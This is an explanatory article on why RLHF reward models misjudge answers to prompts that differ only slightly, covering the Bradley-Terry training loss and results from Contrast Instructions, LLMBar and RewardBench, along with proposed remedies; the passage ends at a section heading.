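# Why reward models misjudge answers when prompts differ only slightly

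## How a reward model learns to score an answer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to a prompt, which can be a question, request or instruction. Chatbot developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. They then use its scores to train a language model or to choose among that model's outputs. The technique is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and suits qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which people recognise more easily than they define.

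Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that many reward models give the higher score to a wrong answer if it is well written and would have suited a slightly different prompt. There are four main explanations. The models may neglect the prompt, or their training comparisons may be too crude to teach fine distinctions. The models may need to reason in writing before they judge, or the better answer may depend on context that the prompt leaves out. Each explanation attributes the error to a different part of the process that produces a score.

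### Collecting the comparisons

Training a reward model starts with preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes an influential way of collecting them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank machine-written answers. The training set held about 33,000 prompts, written by users of OpenAI's models and by the contractors themselves. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking produces many pairs at once, since four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

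The labels are noisy. Any two of the InstructGPT labellers agreed about 73% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists two sources of labels other than people, which are checks against a known correct answer and judgements by language models. Whatever the source of the label, both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

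A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, one list for each token (a word or a piece of one). Its last layer turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token. To build a classifier reward model, also called a scalar or discriminative reward model, developers take that last layer off and fit a small output layer that gives a single number. In the usual design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out with code, the prompt and one answer go in as a continuous text. The new layer works from the list at the final token, because only there has the model processed everything. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes the last step as a weighted sum:

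score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers at the final token, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Anything the model has computed about how well the answer fits the prompt can affect the score only through this sum. The model scores each answer separately, so the rival answer doesn't affect the sum.

Before training, the output is arbitrary. Training gives it a meaning by way of a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, now known as the Bradley-Terry model. Write s(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and d for the gap between two scores:

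d = s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. The training loss for a preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the label. With y₁ as the chosen answer, that is:

loss = −ln P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = ln(1 + exp(−d))

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The gap is 0.5 and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, so the probability assigned to the labeller's choice is 1/1.61, or about 0.62. The loss is −ln 0.62, about 0.47. If the labeller had picked the other answer, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 0.38 and a loss of 0.97.

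Training adjusts all the model's weights in many small steps to lower the average loss. Roitman shows from the gradient that a pair's effect on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives to the pair's label. This factor is 0.38 in the first case above and 0.62 in the second. Pairs that the model already scores far apart in the labeled order have almost no further effect.

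If 62 labellers in 100 would choose the first of two answers, the average loss is lowest when the model scores that answer about 0.5 higher than the second. A wider gap would raise the loss. The size of the gap therefore reflects how strongly labellers agree on which answer is better, and not necessarily how much better it is. A trivial difference that every labeller notices calls for a larger gap than a serious difference that divides them.

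### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

Add 10 to both scores in the example. They become 11.2 and 10.7, the gap is still 0.5, and the probability and the loss stay where they were. The same holds for any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

[s(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [s(x, y₂) + c(x)] = s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)

Zhao (2026) states as a proposition in *From Approximation to Emergence* that two scoring functions give identical preference probabilities if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. This term can take a different value for every prompt, so a reward model could score all answers to a cooking question near 50 and all answers to a tax question near −3, and training would not correct it. A score of 1.2 on its own therefore does not mean that an answer is good, or that it is better than an answer to another prompt that scored 0.9.

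InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores before using them so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero. This set a single zero point for all prompts but didn't remove any differences between them.

An answer should score higher under a prompt it fits than under one it doesn't, but the loss never compares those two scores, because both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt. The model can learn that an answer fits one prompt and not another only indirectly, by seeing that answer, or others like it, win under the first prompt and lose under the second.

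### Where the scores go

The lack of a common scale across prompts does little harm in the two main uses of a reward model, since both also compare answers to a single prompt. The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, which chooses the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues, for instance, had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Adding 10 to all 16 scores would not change which answer was kept.

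Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle runs over many batches of prompts. Left unchecked, it can push the policy towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. The policy then maximises:

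average score − β × (divergence from the reference model)

The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from where it began, so the scores dominate when β is small. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that here too, two scoring functions that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone lead to the same best policy.

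### Implicit and generative reward models

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to do without a separate scorer. For any scoring function, the best policy under the penalty is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(score/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Run backwards, this relation recovers a score from the policy:

s(x, y) = β × ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + (a term that depends only on x)

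Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_ref is the same for the reference model. The last term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when any two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore put the log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss and train a chat model directly on preference pairs. The trained model is also an implicit reward model, whose score measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. With β = 0.1, an answer whose log-probability rises from −60 to −55 scores 0.5, and one whose log-probability falls from −42 to −44 scores −0.2. The first answer scores higher, although the chat model is still far more likely to write the second. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, groups implicit models with classifiers as discriminative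 because both output only a number.

A generative reward model gives its judgement as text. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a version in which a language model reads the prompt and both answers together, then labels the better one, either immediately or after writing a rationale. The simplest way to build such a judge is to instruct an ordinary chat model. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions that ask for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie, and warn against favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that developers have since moved from instructions alone to fine-tuning on judgements, and more recently to reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. Some generative models yield a number instead of written reasons, taken from the probability of a particular verdict token,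 as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), classifiers are still the norm among conventional reward models.

### Measuring accuracy

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. The figure means little unless the labels are sound. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that disagreement among labellers caps accuracy at 60 to 70% on some older test sets. For their own benchmark, RewardBench, they used pairs in which people had verified that one answer was better.

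Its successor, RewardBench 2, mostly uses best-of-four accuracy. The reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and succeeds only if the right answer scores highest, so guessing gives 25%. A result of 60% is therefore respectable on fours but poor on pairs, where guessing gives 50%. No fixed formula converts one measure into the other, because the three comparisons in a set of four all use the right answer's score, and a lucky high score wins all of them. If the comparisons were independent, a guessing model would succeed one time in eight instead of one in four. Neither measure depends on the size of the gap between scores, so 1.2 against 0.7 counts the same as 1.2 against −5.

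### Two questions about primary colours

An average over many pairs can also hide which kinds of difference a model gets wrong. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a subtle difference, taken from its benchmark of similar prompts. One question asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, which describe how inks and dyes mix, and the correct answer is cyan, magenta and yellow. That answer is wrong for the other question, which asks for the three in additive models, which describe how coloured light mixes. The correct answer there is red, green and blue, which would be wrong for the first question.

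The cyan answer must score higher than the red one under the first question and lower under the second. Changing one word in the prompt therefore has to reverse the sign of the score gap, even though the answers stay the same. The answers also differ in how much their wording helps. The cyan answer contains the phrase "subtractive primaries", so under the additive question it is still true but doesn't answer what was asked. The red answer begins "They're", so whether it is true depends on the question.

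## What happens when two prompts differ only slightly

The two questions about primary colours come from Contrast Instructions, the earliest of three tests that established the problem in 2023 and 2024. A conventional test item has one prompt with a good answer and a worse one. An item in Contrast Instructions has two prompts, each with a good answer that is wrong for the other prompt. LLMBar, also from 2023, gave polished wrong answers to language models acting as judges. RewardBench then tested dozens of reward models on LLMBar's answer pairs, and some did far worse than guessing.

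### Matching answers to similar prompts

Shen and colleagues assembled their items automatically from four collections of text that people had rated: answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, translations, summaries, and paraphrases of tweets. To find similar prompts, they used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists line up, and equals 1 when they point the same way. The researchers kept pairs of prompts with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, excluding closer pairs because those prompts may mean the same thing, in which case either answer would do.

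Call the two prompts A and B, and their answers a and b. Each item allows two comparisons:

response consistency: s(A, a) > s(A, b)

instruction consistency: s(A, a) > s(B, a)

Response consistency requires the reward model, when given one of the two prompts, to score that prompt's own answer above the other prompt's answer. Instruction consistency requires the model to score the same answer higher under its own prompt than under the other prompt.

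The researchers then trained five classifier reward models, one on each collection and one on all four together. Each started from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta with seven billion weights. Averaged over the four collections, the separate models matched answers to prompts correctly 53.6% of the time and prompts to answers 49.4% of the time. The combined model did no better, at 53.0% and 48.8%. Three of the researchers also judged 100 randomly chosen items, and their majority verdict was right 82.8% and 81.7% of the time.

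The reward models could usually tell a better answer from a worse one when both responded to one prompt, averaging 75.6% accuracy on ordinary test pairs from the same four collections. But they could hardly tell an answer to the given prompt from an answer to a similar one. Their response consistency was 60.1% on the tweets, 56.4% on the translations, 50.1% on Stack Exchange and 47.7% on the summaries. People scored at least 78% on every collection.

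People also scored below 100%, perhaps partly because some items have no clear right answer. In one, the task is to paraphrase a tweet, and both prompts contain tweets about the American football player EJ Manuel being the first quarterback picked in the draft. The two model answers say nearly the same thing, so either would pass as a paraphrase of either tweet. Automatic construction produces some items like this, on which no scorer could do much better than guess. Such items can't fully explain the reward models' errors, since people faced the same kind of item and still got more than four in five right.

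### Why matching prompts to answers is a different test

The 49.4% looks like the worse of the two results, but it says less about the reward models. Instruction consistency compares scores across prompts, which have no common scale. Suppose a reward model gives the two colour answers these scores:

| | Cyan answer | Red answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive question | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Additive question | 0.4 | 1.0 |
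| Additive question, with 3 added | 3.4 | 4.0 |

With the scores in the top two rows, the model passes every comparison. Each question's own answer scores higher, and each answer scores higher under its own question. If the third row replaces the second, the two answers' scores under the additive question still differ by 0.6, so the training loss and response consistency don't change. But the cyan answer now scores 3.4 under the question it doesn't answer and 1.2 under the one it does. Only the red answer still scores higher under its own question, so instruction consistency drops from 100% to 50%.

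A reward model that ranked every pair of answers perfectly could therefore get 50% on instruction consistency. Shen and colleagues expected the lower figure because standard training ranks answers but never prompts, so it resembles only response consistency. A low figure would also do little harm in practice, since the main uses of a reward model don't need a common scale across prompts. The 53.6% still needs explaining.

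### What a scorer that ignores the prompt would get

A prompt-blind scorer gives an answer the same score whatever the prompt. It may reward clear sentences, sound facts and a helpful tone, and it could do well on ordinary test pairs. But if it scores the cyan answer above the red one, it does so under both questions, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. Barring ties, its accuracy is exactly 50% when both prompts of each pair count. The formula in Shen and colleagues' paper counts only one prompt from each pair, but which prompt is labelled A is arbitrary, so the expected accuracy is still 50%.

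A little algebra shows how near to that the trained models came. With both prompts counted, some pairs yield two right verdicts, some yield one and some yield none, and:

accuracy = (share with two right) + ½ × (share with one right)

Since the three shares add up to 100%, it follows that:

2 × accuracy − 100% = (share with two right) − (share with none right)

For the reward models, at 53.6%, the difference is about 7 percentage points. For the human judges, at 82.8%, it is about 66.

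A reward model's scores can depend on the prompt even when its accuracy is near 50%. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's general appeal and its fit to the prompt. The cyan answer has an advantage of 1.5 in appeal, and whichever answer fits the question has an advantage of 1.0 in fit. Under the subtractive question, the cyan answer leads by 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5, which is right. Under the additive question, it leads by 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, which is wrong. Accuracy is 50%, the same as for a scorer that ignores the prompt, although changing one word moved the gap by two points. A result near 50% means that the prompt seldom decided the ranking, while the change in the gap shows whether the prompt had any effect.

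Accuracy on ordinary test pairs reveals little about this problem, since it can barely change while consistency improves. When Shen and colleagues trained reward models on additional examples in the Contrast Instructions format, response consistency rose to 64.2% and instruction consistency to 62.9%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. They call the comparison unfair because the training examples had the same format as the test. They also tried two methods that don't copy the test format: replacing words in the training answers with synonyms, and averaging each score with the scores of similar training examples. Together, these methods raised response consistency to 57.3%, instruction consistency to 54.1%, and ordinary accuracy by 0.3 points.

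The paper's explanation is that ordinary collections contain many easy pairs, with one clearly good answer and one clearly bad, so a scorer can do well on average by getting those pairs right. On the tweets and the summaries, reward scores had a fair overall correlation with human ratings, but with much more scatter among answers that people had rated as close.

### Wrong answers that look better

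LLMBar gives the wrong answer a built-in advantage, whereas Contrast Instructions favors neither answer. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* to test language models as judges. They objected that existing tests mostly measured taste. In one item from an earlier dataset, the prompt asked for any yes-or-no question, and the answer labeled better asked about lunch while the other asked about a meeting. Human agreement was only 66% and 63% in two of the earlier datasets. For LLMBar, the researchers included a pair only if one answer followed the instruction and the other did not.

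The result was 419 pairs in five subsets:

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing datasets of compared answers, checked and often edited by hand |
| Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar request in the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar request that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at a plausible but unhelpful answer |
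| Manual | 46 | The authors' own construction |

The Neighbor subset bears most directly on small differences between prompts. Each of its requests comes from one of three public datasets and is paired with the most similar other request below a similarity limit, which keeps the two from meaning the same thing. The right answer is a reply to the original request from a fairly weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. The wrong answer is the dataset's own reply to the similar request, written by ChatGPT, a human volunteer or text-davinci-003 (an earlier OpenAI model), depending on the dataset. Because these sources are stronger than the LLaMA model, the wrong answer tends to be more fluent than the right one.

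The paper's worked example begins with a request for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The neighbouring request asks how to calculate the surface area of any cube. LLaMA-7B wrongly answered the first request with "144", which the authors corrected by hand to 96 (six faces of 4 × 4). The rival answer explains the calculation in two sentences and ends with the formula 6s². It is longer and more informative, but it doesn't give the number requested.

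GPTInst follows the same plan, except that GPT-4 writes the neighbouring request, usually by replacing a phrase with a related one. For example, a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" became one about "bigger fish to fry". This makes GPTInst less varied than Neighbor. GPTOut and Manual usually have no neighbouring prompt. In one GPTOut pair, the user requests a nickname. The right answer first asks for an interesting fact about the user, while the wrong one offers "Nickname". In one Manual pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The right answer mentions an independence referendum in one short sentence, while the wrong one gives a paragraph on Catalan culture, economics and politics that doesn't cover the event.

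The authors then applied adversarial filtering, which means keeping the items that some chosen model gets wrong. They showed each candidate pair to four judges built on ChatGPT, once in each order, which made eight verdicts. If a majority of the eight were right, they dropped the pair. They checked the survivors by hand and repaired or discarded any with a doubtful label. (The Natural pairs went through the checking by hand but not the ChatGPT filter, and the Manual pairs were written to be hard in the first place.)

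To check the labels, two authors who had not curated the dataset judged each of 80 randomly chosen pairs. They agreed on 94% of them (18 of 20 Natural pairs and 57 of 60 from the other four subsets), well above the agreement of about 73% between InstructGPT's labellers. This rules out the explanation that the models misjudge these pairs because even careful readers disagree on them.

Zeng and colleagues tested three existing reward or preference models on the pairs. On Natural, the three got between 63.5% and 70.0% right. On Neighbor, all three did worse than random guessing. Two reward models from the AlpacaFarm project got 17.9% and 38.1%, and SteamSHP, which reads both answers together, got 23.1%.

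### RewardBench's Chat Hard results

RewardBench carried the test over to a much larger field in 2024. Lambert and colleagues put all 419 LLMBar pairs into a section called Chat Hard, along with 37 pairs from another benchmark in which the two answers had received similar ratings. They evaluated 75 models for the paper. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for seven of them:

| Model | Kind | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
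|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | classifier | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | classifier | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 76.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | implicit | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 71.7 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | implicit | 58.0 | 75.4 | 65.2 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| StableLM-Zephyr-3B | implicit | 74.0 | 81.3 | 18.5 | 36.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | generative | 97.0 | 53.0 | 80.4 | 74.5 | 76.1 |
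| GPT-3.5 Turbo | generative | 82.5 | 14.9 | 34.8 | 60.6 | 32.6 |

The contrast is clearest in Starling-RM-34B, which chose the right answer in 91 of the 100 Natural pairs but only 42 of the 134 Neighbor pairs (31.3%). Guessing would get about 67 of the 134 right, and 42 is more than four standard deviations below that, too far to be explained by bad luck. The model's 57.2% average for the whole section doesn't show the gap between Natural and Neighbor. Greater size didn't improve the Neighbor result, since the smaller Starling reward model, with 7 billion weights instead of 34 billion, also scored 31.3%, although it did worse on Natural.

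ArmoRM, another classifier, got 67.9% on Neighbor, so the low scores can't be a fixed property of classifiers. The worst result in the table came from an older, much smaller OpenAssistant classifier, which got 5.2% on Neighbor and no pairs right in GPTOut or Manual. Differences of a few points mean little because the margin of error is about fourteen points either way on the 46 Manual pairs and about eight on the 134 Neighbor pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's 53.0% on Neighbor is therefore statistically the same as guessing.

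Lambert and colleagues attribute the difficulty to pairs written in a similar style "but with slightly different subjects". They add that most reward models struggle to pick up a small change in a prompt's context. The results support the point about subjects, but the point about style doesn't fit Neighbor well, because the two answers there deliberately come from sources of unequal strength. That inequality is a large part of why a model can score 31%.

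### How a score can fall far below 50%

A prompt-blind scorer gets 50% on Contrast Instructions because each mistake under one prompt is matched by a correct choice under the other. LLMBar tests each pair of answers only under the real request, so mistakes aren't offset in this way. For example, the scorer never has to compare "96" and the formula under the general question, where the formula would be right. A prompt-blind scorer's accuracy on Neighbor is therefore the share of pairs in which the right answer is also the more appealing one. If the wrong answer is more appealing in 80% of the pairs, the scorer gets 20%. The better the scorer is at recognising fluent, informative text, the more often it picks the wrong answer.

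A score far below 50% thus reflects both how much more appealing the wrong answers are and how little the fit to the prompt offsets that appeal. Suppose again that a scorer adds appeal and fit, and that the formula leads "96" by 1.5 in appeal but trails it by 1.0 in fit. The scorer picks the formula, but it would pick "96" if it gave fit a weight of 2.0. It responds to the prompt in both cases. Starling-RM-34B may therefore have taken the request into account even though it scored 31.3%. In about two-thirds of these pairs, any credit it gave for answering the request was too small to change the outcome.

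High scores on Neighbor need the same care, because a reward model that favored plain or short answers regardless of the prompt would also do very well on it. That explanation is plausible for some models but unlikely for ArmoRM, which also scored 93.0% on Natural and 96.9% on RewardBench's easier chat section. The right answers in that section come from stronger models, so a bias toward weak writing would have lowered its score sharply.

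### How much the filtering matters

The adversarial filter lowers all these figures. It kept only pairs on which the ChatGPT judges were right in at most four of their eight verdicts. ChatGPT was therefore almost certain to score low on Neighbor with plain instructions (it got 17.9%), and so was GPT-3.5 Turbo in RewardBench (14.9%), since ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5.

For other models the effect is indirect but can still be large. Suppose a reward model judges 1,000 unfiltered pairs of the Neighbor type and gets 900 right. A filter based on another model keeps 150 of the pairs. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, those 150 might include 80 of the reward model's 100 errors. Its accuracy would then be 70 out of 150, or 47%, instead of 90%. Converting a result on Neighbor into an error rate for unfiltered pairs would require knowing how many pairs the filter removed and how the reward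 model did on them.

The filter can't be the whole explanation, though. If it had only collected errors peculiar to ChatGPT, other models should have scored around 50% or better. But LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, a Meta model that wasn't used in the filtering, scored 19.0% on Neighbor with plain instructions in Zeng and colleagues' tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 32.8% in RewardBench. The mistakes are evidently common to models from different companies. GPT-4 scored 64.2% in the LLMBar paper, and higher with more elaborate instructions, but remained far below the human experts.

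Of the two AlpacaFarm reward models, the one trained on labels from language models scored 17.9%. The one trained on human labels scored 38.1%, which is still worse than guessing. The first model may have inherited the blind spots of the language models that labelled its data, which would make it especially likely to fail on examples selected by a filter built from ChatGPT judges, but two models are too few to settle this.

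Contrast Instructions provides a separate check because it was not filtered against any model. Reward models scored near 50% on it, compared with near 20% on LLMBar. This is what one would expect if the weakness is real and LLMBar's polished wrong answers and filtering lower the scores further.

Neither test can show how often reward models make such mistakes in ordinary use, where one language model writes all the candidate answers to a prompt. In that setting, a fluent answer to a slightly different request appears only when the language model misreads the prompt or drops one of its conditions, such as by giving a method when the user asked for a number. The Natural pairs are closer to everyday comparisons, and Starling-RM-34B judged those well. The hard subsets show how a reward model behaves when the more appealing answer fits the prompt less well. How often that happens in ordinary use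 depends on the language model that writes the answers and on how exacting its users' requests are. All the models in these results date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have since run similar tests on newer ones.

### Small chat models that beat GPT-4

Very small chat models did surprisingly well on Chat Hard. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has half a billion weights. Scored as an implicit reward model, it got 75.4% on Neighbor, the same as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro acting as a judge. Three versions of GPT-4 got between 50.7% and 56.7%. Every Qwen1.5 chat model in the table scored above 70%, whatever its size. The half-billion model is unlikely to be better than GPT-4 at deciding whether an answer meets a request, so its score probably reflects something other than that ability.

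One RewardBench subset pairs answers by GPT-4 Turbo with answers by Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and most reward models get nearly all of these easy pairs right. The half-billion Qwen model got only 9% right and the four-billion version 8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so both Qwen models strongly prefer the weaker model's answers. That preference would raise their scores on Neighbor, where the weaker model wrote the right answer.

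Lambert and colleagues did not test an explanation, so this one is inference. The preference could be for weak writing or for short answers, and one more subset suggests it is for short answers. That subset compares a strong and a weaker model whose answers have almost the same average length, 1,790 characters against 1,774. The two small Qwen models no longer preferred the weaker answers there, and chose the stronger model's answer 65% and 72% of the time.

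An implicit score is a sum over tokens, so a bias towards short answers could arise if training has made a typical token in such answers slightly less probable. Every extra token would then lower the total. At a loss of 0.05 per token, an answer of 20 tokens would score −1 and one of 400 tokens −20 (before multiplying by β), so "96" would outscore almost any explanation of the formula for a cube. Lambert and colleagues also say they designed RewardBench so that right answers are about as long as the wrong ones or shorter, to avoid rewarding length. That design would help a scorer biased towards brevity wherever the right answer is shorter.

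A further experiment in the RewardBench paper suggests that the pattern comes from the comparison with the reference model. RewardBench rescored several implicit models using only the chat model's probabilities. The three largest Qwen models then gained between 25 and 36 points on the easier chat section and lost about 30 on Chat Hard. Their probabilities alone favoured the same polished answers as other scorers did. However, the Qwen documentation doesn't make clear which reference model the developers used in training, and RewardBench found that a wrong reference model can reduce an implicit model's results to about the level of guessing. Some of the odd behaviour may come from such a mismatch. The experiment also left out the smallest Qwen models, so whether the result applies to them is a guess.

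StableLM-Zephyr-3B's results are a separate reason to distrust a high score on Neighbor. The model scored 81.3% on Neighbor but 18.5% on GPTInst. In both subsets, the wrong answer is a good reply to a neighbouring request, so a model that could recognise such replies should do well on both. The subsets differ in who wrote the neighbouring request and in the mix of sources for the answers, and these differences were apparently enough to cause the gap.

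The evidence that a model's judgments depend on the request is more convincing when the model scores well on all the relevant subsets, including those where the better-written answer is right. In the 2024 results, only two models scored above 65% on both Neighbor and GPTInst and above 90% on both Natural and the easier chat section. They were Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large general-purpose model acting as a judge, and ArmoRM, a classifier with eight billion weights.

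## The view that reward models score the answer and neglect the prompt

When a reward model prefers a fluent answer that addresses the wrong question, the simplest explanation is that it gives the question too little weight. On this view, preference training teaches a model what good answers have in common, such as clear structure and a helpful tone, but much less about whether an answer fits the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the usual training widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers while overlooking the prompts.

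### Appeal and fit

Leaving aside any term that depends only on the prompt, a score can again be split into appeal and fit:

s(x, y) = appeal(y) + fit(x, y)

Appeal depends on the answer alone, and fit depends on the prompt and the answer together. The formula doesn't determine a unique split between them, since adding 5 to an answer's appeal and subtracting 5 from its fit to every prompt would leave all its scores unchanged. One way to fix the split is to define appeal as the answer's average score over a large random set of prompts. Fit is then the amount by which a particular prompt raises or lowers the score from that average. For a prompt-blind scorer, fit is always zero. Mao and colleagues similarly divide the reward into a prompt-free and a prompt-related part, and use the prompt-free part to decide which training pairs to prioritise.

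Suppose polish adds 2 to an answer's score and fitting the prompt adds 1. In an ordinary preference pair, the chosen answer may be better in both respects. Its score is then 3 higher, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a 0.95 probability of being preferred. But if a plain answer that fits the prompt is paired with a polished one that doesn't, the gap is 1 − 2 = −1. The right answer then has only a 0.27 probability of being preferred, although the reward model's weights are the same.

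### Why training may stop short of fit

The loss function is one reason to expect such weights. A pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the pair's label. This factor scales what the model learns from the pair about both fit and polish. Before training, the gap is about zero and the factor is about 0.5. Suppose the model learns polish first, because it can recognise polish from the answer alone. Once polish adds 2 to the gap, p is 0.88 and the factor is 0.12. The pair now pushes the model towards fit with about a quarter of its original force, although the model has learned nothing about fit. If fit then adds 1, the factor drops to 0.05.

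Ordinary preference pairs make this neglect of the prompt worse, according to Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for robust reward model). Both answers in a pair are on topic, so no pair includes a good answer to a different prompt. A feature of the answers alone can also predict the labels quite well. If 80% of chosen answers were longer than their rivals, a model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. In the 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, around 60% of chosen answers were longer.

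The gradient argument is weaker when the more polished answer sometimes loses. Suppose the plainer answer wins in 12% of pairs because it fits the prompt better. A model that has learned only polish gives those labels a probability of 0.12, so their factor is 0.88. The average factor over all pairs is 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.21, and half of that comes from the 12% of pairs in which polish misleads. How strongly training pushes the model to learn fit therefore depends heavily on how many such pairs the data contain. That push never falls quite to zero, so longer training would help in principle. In practice there may be little time for it, since Liu and colleagues got their best results from a single pass through the data.

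### What the causal graphs add

Liu and colleagues express the problem as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The prompt and the two answers produce a contextual signal, which is how much better one answer meets the request. The answers alone produce features called artifacts, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. An arrow runs from the contextual signal to the preference label. It is an open question whether a second arrow runs from the artifacts to the label, but a good reward model would behave as if there were none.

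The paper proves that ordinary training can't always tell these two graphs apart. Its proof uses an extreme case, in which the artifacts and the contextual signal rise and fall together exactly. Suppose, for instance, that the chosen answer leads by one unit of polish and one unit of fit in every training pair:

| Weight on polish | Weight on fit | Gap in every training pair | Gap when only the plain answer fits |
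|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three scorers have the same training loss, so the data give no reason to prefer the third. Real data are less extreme, and any pair in which the more polished answer fits the prompt less well helps to tell the scorers apart. The proof therefore shows that a scorer can neglect the prompt without being detected in training, but it does not show that this is common.

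Some misleading features depend on the prompt as well as the answer. Flattery, for example, can mean agreeing with an opinion the user has just stated, and a reward model can reward that only if it takes the prompt into account. A model can therefore be sensitive to the prompt and still misjudge the answer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) splits the model's joint representation of prompt and answer into factors that should decide the score and factors that shouldn't, such as length and flattery. The output layer receives only the factors that should count, while a further training objective removes information about preferences from the rest.

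### Training on mismatched prompts and answers

If ordinary pairs never include a good answer to the wrong prompt, one remedy is to add pairs that do. Liu and colleagues gave each prompt the answers from two other randomly chosen examples, which yields 14 new comparisons per prompt. Eight of them pair one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own answer is labeled the winner even if it was rejected in the original pair. The other six pair two borrowed answers and are labeled ties.

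The worked example shows why this should help. When a plain answer that fits is paired with a polished borrowed one, the model gives the label a probability of 0.27. The factor 1 − p is then 0.73, about fifteen times the 0.05 of the ordinary pair. A tie label sets the target probability at 0.5, so if two borrowed answers differ by 2 in polish, training narrows the gap. If answers tied perfectly under unrelated prompts, they would all have the same appeal, and only fit could separate them.

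The ordinary reward model that Liu and colleagues set out to repair was not ignoring the prompt, because it judged more of the new comparisons correctly than a model that ignored the prompt could have. They ran an ordinary model on a random half of the new comparisons and kept only those on which its probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million, so they kept about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million comparisons they tested. On the rest, nearly two-thirds, the model was already close to the intended verdict. A model that ignored the prompt could have come that close on at most 43%. If it scored all answers equally, it would match the ties, which are six of every 14 comparisons, but miss every win. If it strongly preferred some answers to others, it would lose at least as many ties as it gained wins.

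A further experiment showed that a reward model trained in the ordinary way learned preferences that had nothing to do with the prompt. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data, then trained one model in the ordinary way and another with mismatched answers. When they added the same opening to randomly selected new answers, the ordinary model favoured them more strongly than the other model did.

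### CROME's altered answers

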